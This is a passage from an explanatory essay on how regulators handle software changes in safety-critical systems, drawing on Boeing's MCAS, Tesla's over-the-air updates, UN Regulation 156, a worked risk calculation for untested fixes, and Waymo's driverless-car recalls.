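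The most useful part of a plan may be the limit it sets on changes. If Boeing had held a similar approval for adjusting MCAS by up to 0.6 degrees, increasing that to 2.5 degrees would have required a new review, regardless of how important anyone at Boeing thought the change was. A limit wouldn't have helped with Waymo's new prediction method if the plan had allowed such improvements and its tests had included no school buses.

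### Updates over the air

Many cars now receive software through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. In 2018, Consumer Reports measured a Tesla Model 3's stopping distance from 60 miles an hour at 152 feet, which it considered too long. Tesla sent out new braking software within days, and the distance fell to 133 feet. In October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software that made some cars brake for no reason. It began withdrawing the update within hours, and later recalled 11,704 cars.

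American regulators approved neither update in advance. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a defect. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 156, an authority must first approve the maker's process for managing updates. The maker then checks whether each update affects anything covered by the car's approval and, if it does, goes back to the authority. This check is similar to aviation's change-impact analysis. The FDA's plans are stricter in one respect, because the regulator agrees to the tests and the pass mark before the new version exists.

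### The cost of waiting

Slow approval can also kill people. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began working on a correction to MCAS. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without the correction the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened before the correction was ready.

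Whether to release a fix before testing it properly depends on how much harm the delay and a possible bad fix are likely to cause. Suppose a known fault in the pump injures one patient a month and proper testing takes two months, so waiting means two more injuries. An untested fix has perhaps a 15% chance of being bad, the low end of the range that Yin and colleagues found for operating systems. If a bad fix would injure ten patients before anyone withdrew it, releasing the fix untested would cause 1.5 injuries on average, which is slightly better than waiting. If a bad fix would injure twenty, the average would be three, which is worse than waiting. A maker can reduce the number of patients a bad fix would injure by sending the fix to a few hospitals first.

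It is often safer to restrict what the system does until a tested fix is ready. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). On the same day, it issued a second recall because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. That problem is harder to handle with a restriction, because police can direct traffic on any street. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes both recalls.

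Airbus could also go back to an earlier version with a service record, but would lose the protection that L104 had added. Boeing had no such version, because every 737 MAX had carried MCAS from its first passenger flight. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA didn't let it carry passengers again for twenty months.
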